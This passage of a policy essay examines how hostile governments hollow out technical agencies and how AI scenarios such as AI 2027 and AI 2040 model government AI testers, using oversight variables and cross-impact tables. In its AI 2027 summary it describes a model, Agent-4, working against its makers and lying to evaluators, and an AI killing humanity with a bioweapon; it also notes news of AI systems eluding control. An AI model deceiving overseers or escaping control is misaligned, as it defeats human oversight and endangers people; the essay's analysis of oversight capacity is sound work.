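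The most likely explanation for the fall in deforestation is that the government used its existing inspectors and landowners expected it to. Ibama's fines and other sanctions in the Amazon more than doubled in early 2023, compared with the same months of the previous four years. In Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026), Ane Alencar, a scientist at the research institute IPAM, credited political will. Cattle prices also fell in 2023, which made cleared land less profitable and may have contributed, but nobody has yet separated the effects properly. Changes of president do not fully explain the earlier rise in deforestation either, because it began in 2012, when Congress pardoned many past offenders.

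Brazil's recovery has not yet had to survive another hostile president. Lula beat Bolsonaro's son Flávio in the October 2026 election, though Flávio refused to concede, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

### How often governments close agencies

A scenario writer may also want to know how likely an agency is to disappear altogether. Researchers measure this with a hazard rate, the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has lasted until then.

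Early work suggested that US federal organizations rarely closed. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Herbert Kaufman, 1976) found that 148 of the 175 that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973, which means about a third of 1% closed each year. But Kaufman compared only two dates, so he missed every agency the government created and closed in between.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) corrected this by following agencies created from 1946 onward. By 1997, the government had ended 62% of them. The risk rose with political turnover, such as when the party that held the presidency at an agency's creation lost it. Lewis later found that agencies designed to be insulated from the president tended to last longer. After *Slaughter*, Congress has fewer ways to provide that insulation.

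An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that politicians seldom close a new agency immediately because they learn about it mainly from its failures, which are rare. The risk rises over the first years as evidence accumulates, then falls because most of the agencies that remain have shown that they are worth keeping.

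A modest increase in an agency's yearly risk of closing can matter over a presidential term. If the risk is normally 3% and a hostile administration doubles it, the agency's chance of lasting four years drops from about 89% to 78%.

The AI testing center is young, has no founding statute and came under a president of the other party when it was about fourteen months old. All three factors should raise its risk of termination above the average. It has survived so far, although a researcher who identified agencies by name would have to decide whether its two name changes count as terminations.

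An agency's survival is weak evidence that it can still do its work. INDEC, ERS, NIFA, INPE and Ibama all survived the events described here, so a study of terminations would record no change at any of them. A scenario writer who uses termination rates to estimate the chance that an AI testing office stops being useful will therefore get a number much too low.

### What backsliding governments do to their bureaucracies

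Noll placed sabotage in a wider pattern using work by Michael Bauer and Stefan Becker (2020), who proposed that a populist government's approach to the bureaucracy depends on whether it wants a strong state and how robust a bureaucracy it inherits. In their account, a government that wants a strong state will capture a weak bureaucracy, while one that distrusts the state will dismantle it. If the bureaucracy is robust, the first tends to settle for reform and the second resorts to sabotage. They classified Viktor Orbán's Hungary as capture and Trump's first term as sabotage.

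The same methods recur across these types. Bauer and Becker list centralizing an agency's structure, centralizing its resources, politicizing its staff, politicizing its norms and reducing its accountability to outsiders. *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration*, which Bauer, Guy Peters, Jon Pierre and colleagues edited in 2021, collects case studies from countries including Hungary, Poland, Mexico and Venezuela. Replacing senior officials with loyal ones is probably the most common step. The chapter on Italy describes a bureaucracy that populist governments did not damage much, in a country where coalitions rarely last long enough to complete a purge.

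*A Costly Commitment* (2024), by Luca Bellodi, Massimo Morelli and Matia Vannoni, comes closer to measuring the average effect than case studies can, because editors of case studies choose countries where something happened. It uses more than 20 years of data on some 8,000 Italian municipalities to compare towns where a populist barely won the mayor's office with towns where one barely lost, since such towns should otherwise be similar. Populist mayors forced out more top officials. Under them, the share of municipal staff with degrees fell sharply and more of the towns' contracts ran over budget.

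This is good evidence that a change of leader can reduce expertise, but it doesn't test the effect of backsliding, because populism is different from backsliding and an Italian mayor cannot weaken courts or postpone elections. Cross-national tests of whether backsliding itself lowers technical capacity are harder to trust, partly because the usual data on both come from similar expert ratings. An expert who dislikes a government may give it low ratings on both.

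Peru's national tax agency is a clear counterexample. Alberto Fujimori's government rebuilt it into one of the region's best shortly before he closed Congress in 1992. *Reforming the State* (Francisco Durand and Rosemary Thorp, 1998) describes how the agency shed most of its old staff, tested applicants and paid new hires far more. Tax revenue roughly doubled as a share of national income within a few years, although the end of hyperinflation accounts for some of that. Fujimori needed the money, and a strong tax agency posed little threat to him.

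Backsliding therefore seems to be a better predictor of who will control an agency than of how capable it will be. Leaders have reason to keep or improve capacities that serve them, such as tax collection, and to ruin or redirect those that produce embarrassing facts or punish their supporters. A model-testing office has both kinds, since it can warn a leader about a rival's cyberweapons and can also report that a favored company's product is unsafe.

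### How closely AI bodies resemble these cases

| Body | Speed of decline | Depth | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDEC | Months after the first removals | Official inflation about a third of an independent estimate | Eleven months under a new government; the figures for 2007–15 remain unusable |
| ERS and NIFA | About a year from the announcement to the lowest point | Staff down by nearly half; ERS research output halved | Headcount and output in two to three years; experience in five or more |
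| Ibama | Ten years for staff, about one for sanctions | Inspectors down 47%; Amazon forest fines down 44% | Sanctions within months of a new government; staff incomplete after more than two years |
| INPE | Director dismissed within eight months | Measurement continued, with some delay in publication | Little to repair |

Technical bodies declined in about a year or less wherever a government deliberately weakened them, and how long they took to recover depended on what the government had damaged. A new government could restore honest reporting or the will to enforce the law within about a year. Replacing experienced staff took several times as long, even with money for hiring.

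By this standard, the instruction that reportedly stopped the AI testing center from publishing should be easy to reverse, as long as the testers have stayed and kept their records. Losing its testers would hurt the center more than losing statisticians hurt INDEC. Statisticians had agreed on how to build a price index long before 2007, so INDEC's new managers could follow established manuals. The center is still drafting basic guidance on how to measure what a model can do, and it has few former employees to call back.

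Staffing is more volatile in a small team. ERS lost 121 people in its worst year and still had 131 economists. A team of 20 to 30 that lost the same share would have 11 to 17 people left. But a small team needs only about ten good recruits to recover, and a determined government could probably find them within a year.

Knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly, so a newcomer has less to catch up on than a new farm economist does, and losing a veteran may do less damage. But an interruption does more damage, because an office that stopped work for eleven months, as long as INDEC's repair took, would resume with a different generation of models in use. Eleven months is also longer than the gap between China's best model and the American frontier, which the center judged to be eight months in spring 2026.

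Outsiders would also have more trouble noticing a decline at an AI oversight body. Cavallo could check INDEC's work because supermarkets post their prices, and anyone with satellite images can check INPE's. Researchers can independently test an AI model after its release, but before then they depend on results from the developer and any government testers it has given access.

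## What published AI scenarios assume about oversight bodies

The older cases suggest that a hostile government can ruin much of a technical agency's work within about a year. AI scenario writers seldom allow for this. They pay much more attention to how fast AI improves and who controls it than to whether government testers can still do their jobs. Their assumptions can be compared by asking which body oversees AI, whether the writers take its competence for granted, whether politics changes it during the story, and whether its strength or weakness changes the ending.

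### One meeting with the testers

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over its research. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers meant it as a forecast and based it partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold.

In AI 2027, the US testing center, AISI, appears only once before the story splits into two endings. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and AISI, mainly to stay on good terms with the executive branch. Officials are most interested in using the model for cyberwarfare. The story doesn't mention AISI's competence, any test it runs or any advice it gives.

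The most alarming test result comes from an outside evaluator. In July 2027 it retrains Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model, on public data about biological weapons and finds that the model can then help amateurs design one. OpenBrain still releases the model that month.

Britain's institute fails for a different reason. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with it before deployment, but the company counts only release to outsiders as deployment. It keeps its best models for its own use, so the institute knows nothing about them. Nothing in the story suggests that the institute has lost staff or money.

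*AI 2027* includes a purge inside its fictional AI company, OpenBrain. In May 2027, the company's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone working on its models. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their influence. The scenario treats this as only somewhat damaging, because AI is already doing much of the work. *AI 2027* therefore considers what happens when a government screens AI experts for their opinions, but it doesn't apply the idea to the government's own testers.

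In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. After a public outcry, the White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and government employees. The committee helps manage OpenBrain, so it resembles a company board more than a regulator.

The oversight committee's decision separates the two endings of AI 2027. In one, development races ahead and an AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies and get the company to shut it down.

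The slowdown ending also raises the question of who controls the overseers. The committee grows to include the president, other officials and the heads of several AI companies. During the 2028 election, its members give both parties equal access to a superhuman AI as a campaign adviser, partly on principle and partly because somebody might otherwise expose them. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election. The AI Futures Project describes the result as a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity." It adds that it does not endorse many of the choices in this ending.

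### An oversight system for a wiser government

*AI 2040* (2026), also called Plan A, is the AI Futures Project's second large scenario and describes what the group wants to happen. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and they send new AI chips only to data centers that both countries can inspect. Developers have to publish their research and training methods, but customers' ordinary conversations with AI stay private.

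Several groups therefore share oversight. Each country regulates its own companies, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their notes to an interview with Kokotajlo. Foreign auditors check the data centers, and independent researchers anywhere can read the published records.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare why he would not rely on a government regulator alone. It would consist of only a few people, who might lack expertise, and companies might buy or capture them. He said a regulator might also bully a company that the government dislikes. If everyone could see what all the companies were doing, outsiders would notice when one was punished for something its competitors also did. These remarks come closer than anything in *AI 2027* to considering that a regulator might lack competence or independence.

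*Plan A* pays much less attention to why a government would accept such a system. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that America "makes only good choices" in it, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The scenario doesn't specify who wins the 2028 presidential election, but the winner carries out the AI policy they campaigned on. The plan's appendix on possible failures does consider regulators who defer too much to companies.

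A scenario that describes a hoped-for outcome can reasonably assume that the government wants the plan to work, but it also has to assume that the next two governments will. Plan A would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. A president who disliked it could keep the agreement in force but leave the American inspectors' posts unfilled.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that outside evaluators can give an agency technical knowledge but not legal authority or the means to enforce a decision. Friedman notes that *AI 2040* gives its own plan only a 3–15% chance of happening. It also estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Stripping one country's inspectorate of its capacity would impair the agreement without drawing much attention.

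Plan A has one protection that the US testing center lacks. In 2026 the administration could reportedly stop the center from publishing without upsetting anyone powerful. Under Plan A, if a president stopped publishing records from American data centers, Chinese inspectors would notice at once and China could stop publishing its own, so the president would have a selfish reason to leave the system alone.

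Kokotajlo later told Lawfare, in August 2026, that serious domestic regulation should probably have come before the deal with China. Two days after the recording, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for such regulation.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over the development of human-level AI. Its proposals include mandatory reports to senior officials and a board of experts whose decisions Congress would make binding. Since *Slaughter*, decided a year later, the president could probably dismiss the members of a board with that much power. Congress could more easily protect members of an advisory board from dismissal, but such a board couldn't stop the project.

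### Scenarios that leave policy out on purpose

The British government's AI scenarios are meant to help officials test their policies. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, made its first set in 2023. It chose five uncertainties, including how capable, safe and widely used AI would be, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most useful.

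The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute helped with the update, but the strength of bodies like it is not one of the six.

The office excluded every policy response by the UK government, including the British institute, because officials could not use a scenario that already contained a strong institute to consider whether they should pay for one.

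This reason doesn't apply to foreign bodies. For the British government, the condition of the American testing center is an external factor, like the supply of Chinese chips. If the American center stopped sharing its results, British testers would have to learn more on their own. The office noted that US policy had moved from safety toward growth, but none of its six uncertainties covers how well other governments can test AI.

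The closest measure is security, which the 2023 set called safety. It covers whether AI systems stay under control and how much harm criminals and hostile states do with them. These outcomes can have several causes. In the "Slow Burn" scenario, security scores 4 even though investment cuts have held back safety research. AI has improved more slowly than expected, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. A country with excellent testers and much more dangerous AI might get the same score, so an official deciding whether to hire more testers cannot use the score to tell the two situations apart.

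The office also expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they become more capable. So a testing office could fall behind even if its staff and budget stayed the same.

Speed plays a similar role in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The think tank charts them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. It warns that accelerating progress could outstrip human oversight. That is plausible, but overseers can also fall behind if a government dismisses half of them, even if AI progress doesn't speed up. Such dismissals wouldn't move a scenario along either axis of the chart.

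| | Who oversees AI | Is competence assumed? | Does politics change the body? | Does it alter the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the leak | AISI attends a briefing; outside evaluators test one model | Assumed or ignored | No | Hardly |
| *AI 2027*, after the leak | Committee of executives and officials | Varies; outside experts join in one ending | Yes, public anger creates it | Yes, through one vote |
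| *AI 2040: Plan A* | National regulators, foreign auditors and the public | Doubted, so the plan relies on openness | The US government chooses well by assumption | Yes, the delay depends on it |
| UK scenarios, 2023 and 2026 | Not one of the main uncertainties | Not scored | UK policy excluded by design | Hidden inside the safety or security score |

### Four treatments and the American record

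A scenario can hold an oversight body constant, as *AI 2027* does with AISI. It places AISI in a meeting in February 2027, but the Commerce Department changed the institute's name and tasks two months after the scenario was published. By the end of 2026 the body had been renamed again and two directors had left. The outdated name matters little, but the body changed too much in those twenty months for a scenario to hold it constant over several years.

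A second treatment places oversight on a single scale from weak to strong. The British scenario sets come closest to this, although their scale measures results. A single scale is not enough, because opposing changes might cancel out. In May 2026, for example, the center gained agreements to test models from three more companies, but in June it reportedly lost permission to publish its assessments.

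In both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, strong oversight appears when a crisis makes it necessary. The American record partly supports this. Alarm about models such as Anthropic's Mythos preceded the June 2026 order on classified testing, and the government restricted Fable 5 within three days of its release. *Introducing Plan A* credits *AI 2027* with predicting something like the fight over Fable. But officials can respond to a crisis faster than they can train evaluators, and the June order provided no new money and relied on existing agencies, one of which had recently lost about a third of its staff.

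Oversight may also be a tool of whoever holds power, as the committee could easily become in the slowdown ending. The removal of Collin Burns and the dismissal of the FTC's Democrats both fit this view. The June order leaves officials a lot of room to favor particular organizations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, no established criteria determine who counts as a "trusted partner" under the order. The White House's request for more money for the testing center fits less well, and no published account describes an altered finding.

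### When a small testing office doesn't matter

Scenario writers can fairly reply that a story cannot follow every agency. *AI 2027* covers chips, spies, elections and a possible war over Taiwan in about 50 pages. An office of twenty or thirty people may not deserve much of that space, especially if AI soon improves too fast for anyone to test it properly.

The argument about speed is right for part of *AI 2027*. The scenario gives a multiplier for how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. If an evaluation takes four weeks, multiplying four by that number gives how many weeks of progress, at the old human pace, the company makes before the testers finish.

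| Date in *AI 2027* | Speed of algorithmic progress | Progress during a four-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | 6 weeks |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 12 weeks |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 40 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 times | 200 weeks, or nearly 4 years |

By September 2027 the testers would be describing a model far behind OpenBrain's latest. Doubling their number might cut the test to two weeks, but the report would still be almost two years out of date, so it would hardly matter whether the office had thirty people or thirteen.

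The skill of AISI's testers matters a good deal in February, when OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. A test would then be about three months behind, which is tolerable for many purposes, and officials still have time to act on it. They also have to decide how much to believe the company's assurances, and good testers could give them an independent view before the crisis. If AISI had lost its best people by then, the scenario might go differently.

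The argument about size is weaker, because a small group of experts changes the outcome in *AI 2027*. The several dozen researchers who help expose Agent-4 would be about as numerous as the staff of the real testing center. They succeed partly because they get access to the model, old copies of it and records of what it said. A testing office of the same size without that access would probably have missed the deception. So a small group's skill and access seem to matter much more than its size.

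Before the vote, the committee hears from researchers who want to stop using Agent-4 and from others who think the evidence is inconclusive. It then votes 6–4 to slow down, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. A respected government tester with independent results could easily have swayed a member in either direction. The story includes no such tester. That may be realistic, but the story could have explained the absence in a sentence, as it does when it explains why the British institute knew nothing.

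In slower scenarios, lack of time is also a weaker reason for leaving out political changes to oversight bodies. Only one of the five British scenarios for 2030 has AI outperforming human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Plan A runs until 2040, which is enough time for one government to hollow out a testing office and another to rebuild it, possibly more than once.

Finally, a small office can matter because a law assigns it a task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed the deadline for its evaluation. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

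Suppose the deadline is 30 days and each evaluation takes five people the whole month. An office of 30 can then evaluate six models at once, and an office of 13 can evaluate two. If four companies each submit a model in the same month, the larger office can test them all. The smaller office can test only two, and the other two companies can legally release their models without a completed evaluation. A scenario writer who included this law but assumed a fully staffed office would undercount the untested models.

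## Linking political trajectory to oversight capacity in a scenario

A scenario writer can avoid much of this error by splitting oversight into several variables, making those variables depend on the country's politics, and comparing how fast a weakened office recovers with how fast AI improves. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the numbers is harder because most of them are judgments.

### Five variables instead of one

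A scenario can describe oversight with five variables instead of a single scale. The first two, skill and money, make up most of an office's capacity.

| Variable | What the writer has to decide | US testing center, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can the staff test the newest models well? | Yes, but the team is very small |
| Money | Can the office pay for people and computing? | $10 million a year, plus a small loan |
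| Independence | Can staff report a result their superiors dislike? | Doubtful, with an acting director and an informal line to the White House |
| Legal authority | Does anyone have to act on its results? | No |
| Publication | Can outsiders read the results? | For Chinese models, often; for American models, hardly ever |

Rating oversight capacity on a single axis hides which capacities a body has. Out of 10, the American center might score 7 for skill, 3 for money, 3 for independence, 0 for legal authority and 3 for publication, an average of 3.2. A regulator with strong legal powers and hardly any experts might score 1, 3, 3, 7 and 2 in the same categories, for the same average. Yet the center could discover that a model was dangerous but not stop its release, while the regulator could stop the release but would probably never discover the danger.

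Publication needs the most care to score. Methods, results on foreign models and results on domestic models should get separate scores, since only the last has almost disappeared. A single score of zero, based on a literal reading of the Associated Press's report that the center had stopped publishing, would be too low. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a platform in July that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. The benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

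Authority can also move to another body. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Jay Clayton's White House task force has no statutory authority. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If that happens, the center could keep its staff and budget but lose influence. A scenario should record who holds each power as well as how strong that power is.

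### Making capacity depend on politics

The next step is to choose a political variable and estimate the other variables separately for each of its values. Suppose, for illustration, that a writer thinks there is a 30% chance that executive power in a country concentrates further over the next four years. The writer then puts the chance of low testing capacity at 70% if power does concentrate further and 30% if it doesn't.

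Multiplying along each row gives the probability of every combination.

| | Low capacity | Adequate capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentrates further | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Power does not concentrate further | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Total | 42% | 58% | 100% |

The chance of both concentrated power and low capacity is 21% (0.30 × 0.70). A writer who treated the two variables as independent would multiply 30% by the overall 42% chance of low capacity and get 12.6%. This underestimates the chance of the worst combination by two-fifths, even though the overall probability for each variable is correct.

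Half of the low-capacity futures in this example occur without any further concentration of power. A flat budget or uncompetitive pay can weaken an office even in a healthy democracy, so a writer who included weak testers only in authoritarian scenarios would leave out those futures.

The 9% combination also occurs. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, rates democracies using the judgments of thousands of experts. Its 2026 report listed Britain among the countries that had newly begun to move toward autocracy, yet Britain's AI testing institute grew over the same period.

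The difference between the two conditional probabilities, here 40 percentage points, measures how strongly the variables are linked. The history of the older agencies suggests a larger difference for independence than for capacity, so a writer might reasonably use 50 points for independence and 30 for capacity.

### Adding a frightening incident

Developments in AI can change how much governments want testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, but a scare could then create "a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI." The same scare would also give officials a security reason to keep test results secret and a political reason to control them.

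Suppose there is a 40% chance of such an incident. The chances below are again illustrative, and they average out to the 70% and 30% used above for low capacity.

| Chance of | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Low capacity, if power concentrates | 80% | 55% |
| Low independence, if power concentrates | 60% | 80% |
| Low capacity, if it does not | 40% | 15% |
| Low independence, if it does not | 20% | 30% |

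In both political settings, the incident makes a capable office more likely and an independent one less likely. A writer who combines capacity and independence on a single axis would conclude that the incident hardly affected oversight, because the two changes nearly cancel. In the setting where power concentrates, for example, the chance of adequate capacity rises from 20% to 45% while the chance of adequate independence falls from 40% to 20%, so their average moves only from 30% to 32.5%.

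Something similar happened in June 2026, when the order on classified testing and the reported halt to the center's public reports both followed alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. Hsiao (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the halt intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess advanced models.

A scare does not always strengthen government testers. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. A scenario should therefore allow for an incident that mainly strengthens private oversight.

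### Adding time

A scenario can represent quick loss and slow recovery of oversight capacity by giving each a yearly probability. Suppose that under a hostile government, an office with adequate capacity has a 50% chance of losing it each year, and an office that has lost it has a 5% chance of regaining it. Under a supportive government, those chances are 5% and 25%, so recovery takes four years on average.

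After one hostile year, the chance of adequate capacity falls from 100% to 50%. After a second, it falls to 27.5% (half of 50%, plus 5% of the other 50%), which leaves about a 73% chance of low capacity.

| Chance of low capacity after | Hostile throughout | Supportive from year 3 | Supportive in years 3–6, then hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 years | 87% | 44% | 44% |
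| 6 years | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 years | 91% | 23% | 79% |

The 50% figure is probably too high for an average hostile government, because the older cases it is based on are well known partly because they went badly. A lower figure would make the decline less certain, but capacity would still recover more slowly than it is lost under any plausible numbers.

Suppose AI advances at roughly the pace of *AI 2027*, so that governments have to make their most important decisions about it after two years. The office is probably weak by then, and a supportive government elected later cannot help. If the same decisions come after eight years, there is time to rebuild. But a longer timeline doesn't guarantee a strong office, because two more hostile years can undo most of the repair, as the last column shows.

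The American political calendar makes the two-year case worse. A two-year path starting at the end of 2026 would end before the next president takes office on January 20, 2029. That president's first full budget would begin in October 2029, and if recruits then needed three years to gain experience, the center would be back to strength in late 2032. An eight-year path would end in 2034, about two years after that, but there would be another presidential election in November 2032.

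Congress could act sooner by putting more money into the budget that starts in October 2027. Even then, the center would have only about 15 months to recruit people, get them security clearances and train them. Publication could resume much sooner.

Political trajectory affects whether the office regains capacity as well as whether it loses it. Where elections can still change the government, the office has some chance of moving from the first column to the second. If power becomes so concentrated that elections can no longer do this, the first column applies however long the scenario runs. Linking the two variables therefore matters even more in slow scenarios than in fast ones.

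### Checking whether the assumptions fit together

A scenario with many variables has too many combinations for anyone to check by intuition. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) gives the example of ten factors with three possible states each, which have 90 possible influences on one another and about 59,000 combinations. Psychological experiments suggest that people can reliably keep track of only about seven interacting things.

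Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets. An analyst lists the factors and their possible states, then judges how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. The rest is addition, using a formula that Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, sets out for energy scenarios. In words:

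**score of a state = sum of the influences on it from the states chosen for all the other factors**

A combination is consistent if each factor's chosen state scores at least as high as any other state of that factor. This means the rest of the scenario does not push any factor toward a different state.

This example applies the method to three factors: executive power (concentrated or checked), capacity (high or low) and independence (high or low). The table gives invented scores for what pushes capacity and independence toward high. The effect on the low state is the same number with the opposite sign.

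| Influence of | On high capacity | On high independence |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated executive power | −1 | −2 |
| Checked executive power | +1 | +2 |
| High capacity | | +1 |
| Low capacity | | −1 |
| High independence | +1 | |
| Low independence | −1 | |
| A frightening AI incident | +3 | −1 |

Nothing in the table influences executive power, because a small testing office hardly affects how a country's politics develop. The assumption that independence promotes capacity is based on survey evidence that experts leave when politicians override them.

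In a country with concentrated power and no incident, high capacity and low independence are an inconsistent combination. High capacity scores −2 (−1 from concentrated power and −1 from low independence), while low capacity scores +2. Such an office would tend to lose its experts. An incident makes the combination consistent. High capacity then scores +1 and low capacity −1, and low independence also scores higher than high independence, which scores −2 (−2 + 1 − 1).

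Without an incident, two of the eight combinations are consistent. In one, power is concentrated and the office is weak and controlled. In the other, power is checked and the office is strong and independent. With an incident, two combinations are again consistent, but the office under concentrated power is strong and still controlled.

This result depends heavily on who fills in the table. A defender of presidential control might argue that a president will invest in an office he or she controls, and that politicians neglect offices nobody controls. That defender would swap the signs of the two influences of executive power on capacity. Without an incident, there are then four consistent combinations. Concentrated power still goes with low independence and checked power with high independence, but capacity can be high or low in each case.

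The two analysts would therefore disagree about capacity but agree about independence. Comparing tables like this is a good way to avoid writing one's own politics into a scenario, and Ross's extension of the method makes it routine by running the same scenario under several influence tables, which Ross calls regimes. However, the analysts may share a mistake, which the comparison would not reveal. For example, both tables have −2 for the effect of concentrated power on independence. If that influence and its counterpart for checked power had a magnitude of 1 instead of 2, concentrated power could coexist with a strong, independent office under either table.

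The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research center, has applied the method to the whole world. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 factors with a total of 45 possible states, and more than 1,800 judgments about how they influence one another. Of 4.05 million possible combinations for 2040, only 11 were fully consistent. Two of the factors were the type of political system and how societies manage the spread of information technology. Illiberal democracy appeared in eight of the 11 combinations, alongside limited, managed and unmanaged rollouts of technology. Managed rollouts appeared with strong democracy, illiberal democracy and strong autocracy. Even a model built from connections between factors did not tie technology policy to one kind of political system, although "managed" is a much broader category than government testing.

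A consistent scenario is not necessarily a probable one. Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe their consistent scenarios as the world's most probable futures, whereas Ross warns that even the shares of simulated pathways ending in each state are not scenario probabilities. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a poor basis for assessing risk, because a cautious estimate may be too high but should not be too low. The first influence table, for instance, rules out low capacity under checked power when there is no incident, yet the earlier example gave that combination a 21% chance overall. A scenario writer can use the method to find contradictions and forgotten combinations, then estimate probabilities separately.

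The judgments remain the main weakness. Ross calls the method structured expert judgment, and it is not a tested model of how societies change. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their team's values influence its scores and that it cannot reflect all worldviews. They plan to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own numbers. Researchers have also begun to fill in such tables with simulated experts, as in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026). This makes it easy to produce many tables, but a hundred simulated experts running on one model may share that model's assumptions, and the model's developer may have an interest in how strong AI testers are.

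### What climate researchers did about governance

Climate researchers faced a similar gap. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five stories about how the world might develop this century, with projections of population, income and education that other modelers can use. The stories described governance, but for years the pathways included no numbers for it. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that hosts the pathway data, scenario analysis has traditionally left out governance, even though research found it to be the main source of doubt about whether countries can cut emissions as planned.

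*Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, 2020) projects a governance score for every country up to 2100 under each pathway. The scores are based on the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys of experts, firms and citizens on six subjects, including corruption, the rule of law and the effectiveness of government. Using data from 173 countries between 1995 and 2015, the paper estimates how a country's average score rises or falls with income per person, the share of people with higher education, and the gap in schooling between men and women. It then calculates future scores from each pathway's existing projections of these three factors.

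In the "rocky road" pathway, where regions are rivals, 30% of the world's people would still live under weak governance in 2050, meaning a score below the median country's in 2015. In the "green road" pathway, almost nobody would. Some of this gap comes from an assumption, made to match the pathways' stories, that countries' unexplained differences shrink over time in the green road but not in the rocky road.

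AI scenario writers could copy the approach of publishing a governance score that every modeler can use and criticize, but the formula itself would be nearly useless for frontier AI. Rich countries such as Germany and Japan score well in every pathway. Most companies that build frontier models are in the United States, where income and education are also high, so the formula would project good governance there almost regardless of politics.

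The projections also contain no declines in development, even in the rocky road scenario. Andrijevic and colleagues call this "scenario optimism" and point to Syria's rapid loss of stability as the kind of event their method cannot produce. The American experience since 2025 is far milder but exposes the same limitation, because a formula driven by slow changes in income and schooling cannot represent a testing office that loses its director in four days.

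### What an author in early 2025 would have predicted

The best test of this approach would be a forecast about the testing center dated early 2025. The first prediction in the table comes from reports at the time. The others reconstruct what a well-informed pessimist would probably have written then, and hindsight may have made them more accurate.

| Likely prediction in early 2025 | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
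|---|---|---|
| Mass firings gut the institute | No mass firing there, but an unknown number of departures | Mostly wrong |
| Its budget falls | Flat appropriation, an extra loan, and a White House request for $28 million | Wrong |
| It stops testing American models | New agreements with three more developers | Wrong |
| Its task turns from safety to security and competition | It did, within five months | Right |
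| The administration controls who leads it | One director removed, one resigned, then an acting head | Right |
| Unwelcome findings stay private | Almost no published results on American models | Right about secrecy; the motive is uncertain |

The pessimist would have been wrong about capacity and mostly right about political control. The defender's influence table allows this combination, while the critic's excludes it unless there is an incident. An author who had included a frightening incident would have come closer to what happened, because testing expanded in 2026 after alarm about new models. The illustrative numbers above were chosen after these events, so their fit is not evidence for them.

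Executive power did become more concentrated. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* found that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, the country consistently scored at least 0.80 before 2017 but scored 0.57 in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president fell to their lowest in over a century. A scenario author who had given this a 30% chance would then have put the chance of low oversight capacity at 70%.

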